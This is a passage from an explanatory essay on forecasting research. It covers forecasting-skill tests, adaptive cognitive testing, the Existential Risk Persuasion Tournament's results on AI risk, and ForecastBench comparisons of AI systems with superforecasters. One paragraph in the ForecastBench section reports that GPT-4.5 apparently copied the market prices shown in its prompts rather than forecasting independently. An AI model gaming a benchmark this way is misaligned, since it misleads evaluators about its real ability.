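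An early draft reported that the test explained more than 60% of the variance in accuracy, and that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The 2025 versions of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* raised the figure for the whole test to 75%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87, which is very high for a one-hour test.

Luck limits how much of the difference in people's forecasting scores any test can explain. Zhu and colleagues' six-question quantile forms had an average internal consistency of about 0.67, where 1 would mean that the questions measured the same thing without error. Two such forms together have a reliability of 2 × 0.67/1.67, or 0.80, under the standard formula for lengthening a test. Even a perfect measure of lasting skill would explain only about 80% of the variance in people's scores on those 12 questions, because the rest is noise.

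Researchers often correct for this by dividing the variance explained by the reliability. Dividing 60% by 0.80 gives 75%, so such a correction could explain the entire increase without any improvement in the test. Better use of the forecasts and tasks together could also explain it. The abstract reports 75% without mentioning a correction. The difference matters to someone deciding whom to hire, because an uncorrected 75% would describe how well the test predicts people's actual scores, while a corrected 75% would describe how well it predicts an underlying skill that nobody observes directly.

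### Finding the most informative tasks

The full set of cognitive tests took about 103 minutes, so the researchers needed to know which ones to keep. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) uses the methods behind university admissions tests such as the GRE to address this question.

A widely used item response model, which Bo, Budescu and colleagues set out for forecasting in *An IRT forecasting model* (2017), gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

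P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An average person (θ = 0) has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, while someone with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance.

A question is most useful when it is hard to predict whether the person will answer it correctly. In this model, it provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about that person. The difficult question provides 0.25 units about the strong candidate and roughly 0.10 about the average one. An easy question with a difficulty of −2 provides only 0.02 about the strong candidate, because she will almost certainly get it right. Information adds up across questions, and the error in the ability estimate is inversely proportional to the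 square root of the total, so halving the error takes four times as much information.

Merkle and colleagues treated each cognitive test as one question. Since test scores aren't simply right or wrong, they rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and used a version of the model designed for such scores. They then divided the information each test provided by the minutes it took. Raven's Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, provided a lot of information but took 11 minutes. The denominator neglect and cognitive reflection tests took two or three minutes each and provided the most information per minute.

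The first study involved 170 people recruited through Facebook, each of whom made 15 forecasts. The model's ability estimates correlated at −0.71 with S-scores. The correlation is negative because people who did better on the tests tended to make smaller errors. A plain average of the test scores correlated almost as strongly for the three sets of tests in the table.

| Tests included | Median time | Correlation with S-score | Variance explained |
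|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 103 minutes | −0.70 | 49% |
| Short set plus Raven's Matrices and an abstraction test | 38 minutes | −0.67 | 45% |
| Short set: cognitive reflection, denominator neglect (two versions), numeracy, vocabulary, number series | 17 minutes | −0.61 | 37% |

About eight months later, 1,194 people took the same tests and forecast 36 quantities, many of them repeated from the first study with new dates. The correlation was −0.67. It was almost the same when the researchers scored these people with settings estimated from the first 170, so an organiser could score new candidates as soon as they finish.

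The correlations might be weaker among people who already forecast seriously. Members of the public probably vary more in ability, which makes differences in accuracy easier to predict. Some may also have forecast badly only because the quantile format confused them. But the link between cognitive tests and accuracy doesn't depend on that format, since Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical tournament.

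### Choosing each test from the previous answers

An adaptive test uses the information measure to choose what each person does next. Merkle and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person.
2. The computer estimates the person's ability from all the tests she has completed.
3. It gives her the remaining test that is most informative about someone with that ability.
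4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no tests remain.

An organiser would stop testing when time ran out or the estimate was precise enough. The researchers checked the procedure by replaying the results of 146 people from the first study who had complete data, revealing each person's scores in the order the computer would have chosen. They have not yet given anyone the tests in this adaptive form.

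The denominator neglect test was chosen first, and it alone had a correlation with accuracy above 0.5 in absolute value. For total testing times between about 25 and 50 minutes, choosing tests by information per minute gave better predictions than choosing by information alone. The correlation levelled off at around 60 minutes, so the last half hour of testing added almost nothing.

The computer chose nearly the same order of tests for everyone, so Merkle and colleagues suggest that a fixed order, or perhaps three orders for different levels of ability, might be enough. Most of the time savings come from dropping slow or uninformative tests, and adapting to each person adds little.

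The information measure is also limited because it describes how much a test reveals about general performance on the cognitive battery, which isn't the same as forecasting skill. The two versions of denominator neglect correlated at 0.82, and the model may overrate both because they measure nearly the same thing. A test with little in common with the others could measure something important about forecasting and still look uninformative. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a single ability is "surely incorrect", but they wanted one number that would predict accuracy.

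### Weak forecasters are easier to identify

Most of the cognitive tests provided more information about people of below-average ability than about people of above-average ability. Someone who ignores denominators or can't continue a simple series will probably forecast badly, but easy tests can't show whether someone who gets everything right will forecast brilliantly.

Test scores predict accuracy less well when an organiser considers only the top scorers. Suppose scores and accuracy follow the usual bell-shaped pattern with a correlation of 0.67. Among the top fifth of scorers, the correlation falls to about 0.39, and the share of variance explained drops from 45% to 15%. This would happen even if the test worked equally well at every level.

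A very different measure also identifies poor forecasters more reliably than the best ones. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the written explanations behind more than 55,000 Good Judgment Project forecasts for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, but past accuracy was a stronger predictor. The method does avoid a mistake made by human readers, whose ratings closely followed the length of an explanation even though length had almost no relation to the forecast's accuracy.

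The kind of forecasting also limits what the FPT's results can show. Its questions ask for the value of a regularly published series about a month ahead, and a sensible forecaster can do fairly well by looking at the recent level and how much it usually moves. Judging whether a new technology will cause a disaster within 50 years also requires other abilities, and a correlation with short-run S-scores provides no direct evidence about them.

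### Using the test to find superforecasters

Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the FPT scored above the 75th percentile. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates that included 20 superforecasters, about 13 of the 20 would be among the 250 highest scorers. An organiser who accepted only those 250 would raise the proportion of superforecasters from 2% to about 5%, but would turn away the other seven.

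The top 20% of test-takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of superforecasters, so many of the 237 others who passed in the example may forecast just as well, at least on these questions. Superforecasters earned their title over months in which they could update often, choose their questions and, later, work in elite teams. Those habits have little chance to matter on the FPT. Month-ahead questions about prices may also be so easy that very good forecasters do as well as exceptional ones. If so, the top 20% and the superforecasters would differ in a harder tournament.

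An organiser who needs competent short-run forecasters could reasonably hire from the top fifth. One who wants the very best could use the test to cut 1,000 candidates to 250 and then run a tournament among them, or set a lower cut-off to lose fewer of the 20.

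## 2025 and 2026: checking the measures against outcomes

People who score well on a one-hour test, or at predicting what their peers will say, may not be able to forecast events decades away. FRI could start checking this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), because its participants forecast both the next few years and the rest of the century.

### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 172 questions. FRI's analysis covers 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and related subjects. Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and could earn money for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

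FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds after months of discussion.

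The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common.

### Good predictors of other people saw less risk

For forecasts about years after 2030, the XPT used a form of Reciprocal Scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts, the higher the participant's reciprocal score. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023), by Rose Hadshar and FRI, reports that within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The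 table shows median forecasts for AI.

| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

These numbers are a reason to worry less about AI if people who predict their peers well also forecast the distant future well. Hadshar called this link plausible but said there was too little evidence to establish it. The most striking drop, from 3% to 0.24%, is also based on only five people.

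The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come more from familiarity with each other's thinking than from better judgment.

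The scoring could also favour low estimates because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Suppose the median forecast of AI extinction is 0.4%, and everyone's prediction of that median lands halfway between it and their own belief. Someone who believes 10% predicts 5.2% and misses by 4.8 percentage points, while someone who believes 0.001% predicts about 0.2% and misses by about 0.2 points. If the penalty is the squared distance, the worried person's is more than 500 times as large. People with low risk estimates would then score higher, whatever the true risk was.

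### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant.

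Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The first part of that explanation is reasonable. If five independent events each have a true probability of 3%, there is an 86% chance that none happens. In that case, a rule that always predicts 0% beats a forecaster who correctly predicts 3%. With so few questions, the rule may not yet have had one of its occasional large losses.

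That explanation doesn't apply to climate technology, where participants expected much more change than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

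The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts mattered several times more for accuracy than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

### Four surprises about AI

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to four outcomes that occurred.

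| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a chance of all four of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But a single burst of progress in language models could produce all four. In the extreme case, where the Olympiad medal guarantees the other three, the chance of all four is the chance of the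 medal, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably nearer 4 to 1 than 65 to 1, since the same models and training methods drove progress on all four.

The Olympiad question is also a real case of a biased crowd. If forecasts were scored by their squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, a forecaster who agreed with them would get a perfect proxy score of 0, and one who said 20% would get 0.031. When scored on the actual outcome, the forecaster who said 20% does much better, with a Brier score of 0.64 compared with 0.95.

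### Why accuracy didn't track views on risk

The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI therefore could not use short-run results to tell whose long-run forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to do.

This weakens the case for reading the 2023 result as a reason for optimism. If predicting peers well were a sign of general forecasting skill, and skill led people to lower estimates of risk, then the more accurate participants should also have given lower estimates. The test is indirect, though, because FRI's summary compares accuracy with views on risk and not with reciprocal scores. The peer measure also concerned forecasts for after 2030, while the outcomes arrived within three years, and a person could be good at predicting peers' long-range forecasts but mediocre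 at predicting near-term outcomes.

The short-run questions may also have been the wrong ones for separating optimists from pessimists. The 2023 report, as quoted by a reader under FRI's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. If two people make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is more accurate, even if they disagree widely about 2100.

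Thirty-eight questions would be too few even if the two camps had disagreed about them. In the earlier example of coin-toss events, the forecaster who is always ten points off still finishes ahead of the perfect forecaster roughly 30% of the time after 38 independent questions. If the questions overlap so much that they amount to ten independent ones, that rises to nearly 40%.

This noise also makes correlations harder to detect. If skill and risk estimates really correlate at 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in measured accuracy reflects skill, the expected correlation between measured accuracy and risk estimates is 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. That is below the roughly 0.15 needed for significance with 169 people. The near-zero results are therefore good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and views on risk, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

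More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including some on which the groups differed. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others cover AI's effect on employment in rich countries and the software industry's share of US GDP. The XPT's organisers plan to compare accuracy over two, eight and eventually 28 years, which would show directly how well accuracy over shorter periods predicts accuracy over longer ones.

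### Forecasts of AI progress since the XPT

FRI now collects AI forecasts more regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts and superforecasters. In one LEAP question, quoted in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved when FRI asked. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years.

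Events with a 5% chance do happen, so that miss alone would prove little. But Todd, a writer who sits on the LEAP panel, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most of the errors underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was more bullish than most, but it was also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

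Todd blames part of his error on linear extrapolation. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects two more points each year will greatly underestimate future scores.

Some forecasts were too slow, but others overestimated AI progress. In 2025, some forecasters expected AI systems to reach about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but scores ended nearer 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove much too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

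Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that he had been underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities. He thought it would be more useful to identify experts whom people should trust. FRI is using LEAP to look for these "top AI forecasters" and hopes to publish what it finds.

The search has the same problem as the XPT's four AI questions. If progress is fast for two years, people who always predict fast progress will have the most accurate forecasts on nearly every benchmark, and their scores will mostly reflect one correct prediction. Better candidates would be people who foresaw both the rapid gains on benchmarks and the slow effects on the economy, or who expected particular benchmarks to stall.

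### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

FRI also measures how well AI systems forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each round now has 250 yes-or-no questions generated from data such as share prices and 250 "market questions" from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so newer systems answer different questions from the ones they did.

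In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) deal with this by adjusting each Brier score for the question's difficulty. On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For data questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from forecasters' results.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) shows how ForecastBench calculates the superforecasters' market score. On 57 resolved questions, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, to get B = 0.0596. It then converts B to the Brier Index using 100 × (1 − √B), which gives about 75.6. On questions of average difficulty, always forecasting 50% would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100.

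In July 2026, FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions. FRI cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot and that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

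Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. It also suspected AI systems of copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 had done, with forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Copying doesn't seem to explain the top scores. Dominus calculated that repeating the price shown would score 70.9, well below Cassi's 76.6. The superforecasters also saw prices. But after correcting for the number of entries tested, Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the market.

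FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in mid-November Alexander was still citing the July comparison. Metaculus has more recent results for human forecasters. In its summer 2026 contest, described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be significant, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the summer contest still outscored every individual bot.

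### Replaying history in Freeciv

More outcomes won't help with questions about what a policy causes, because history happens only once. FRI is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Alexander says researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and play on, as many times as they like.

Suppose a treaty is signed in 1,000 replays of a saved game and blocked in another 1,000, and war follows in 300 games with the treaty and 450 without it. The treaty then lowers the chance of war by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about two. If a forecaster who saw only the saved game predicted a 10-point reduction, researchers can calculate that the forecast was off by about five points, which they could not do for a real treaty.

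The game also separates a conditional question (how likely is war if the players sign a treaty?) from a causal one (how would signing change the likelihood of war?). As with the mask mandates, the answers differ if players sign mostly when war is already likely. About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so accuracy in Freeciv won't carry over directly. FRI's researchers are interested in the gaps in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, which they think may be similar in both settings. This is also an assumption, but they can partly check it because ordinary forecasts and many conditional ones resolve in real life too.
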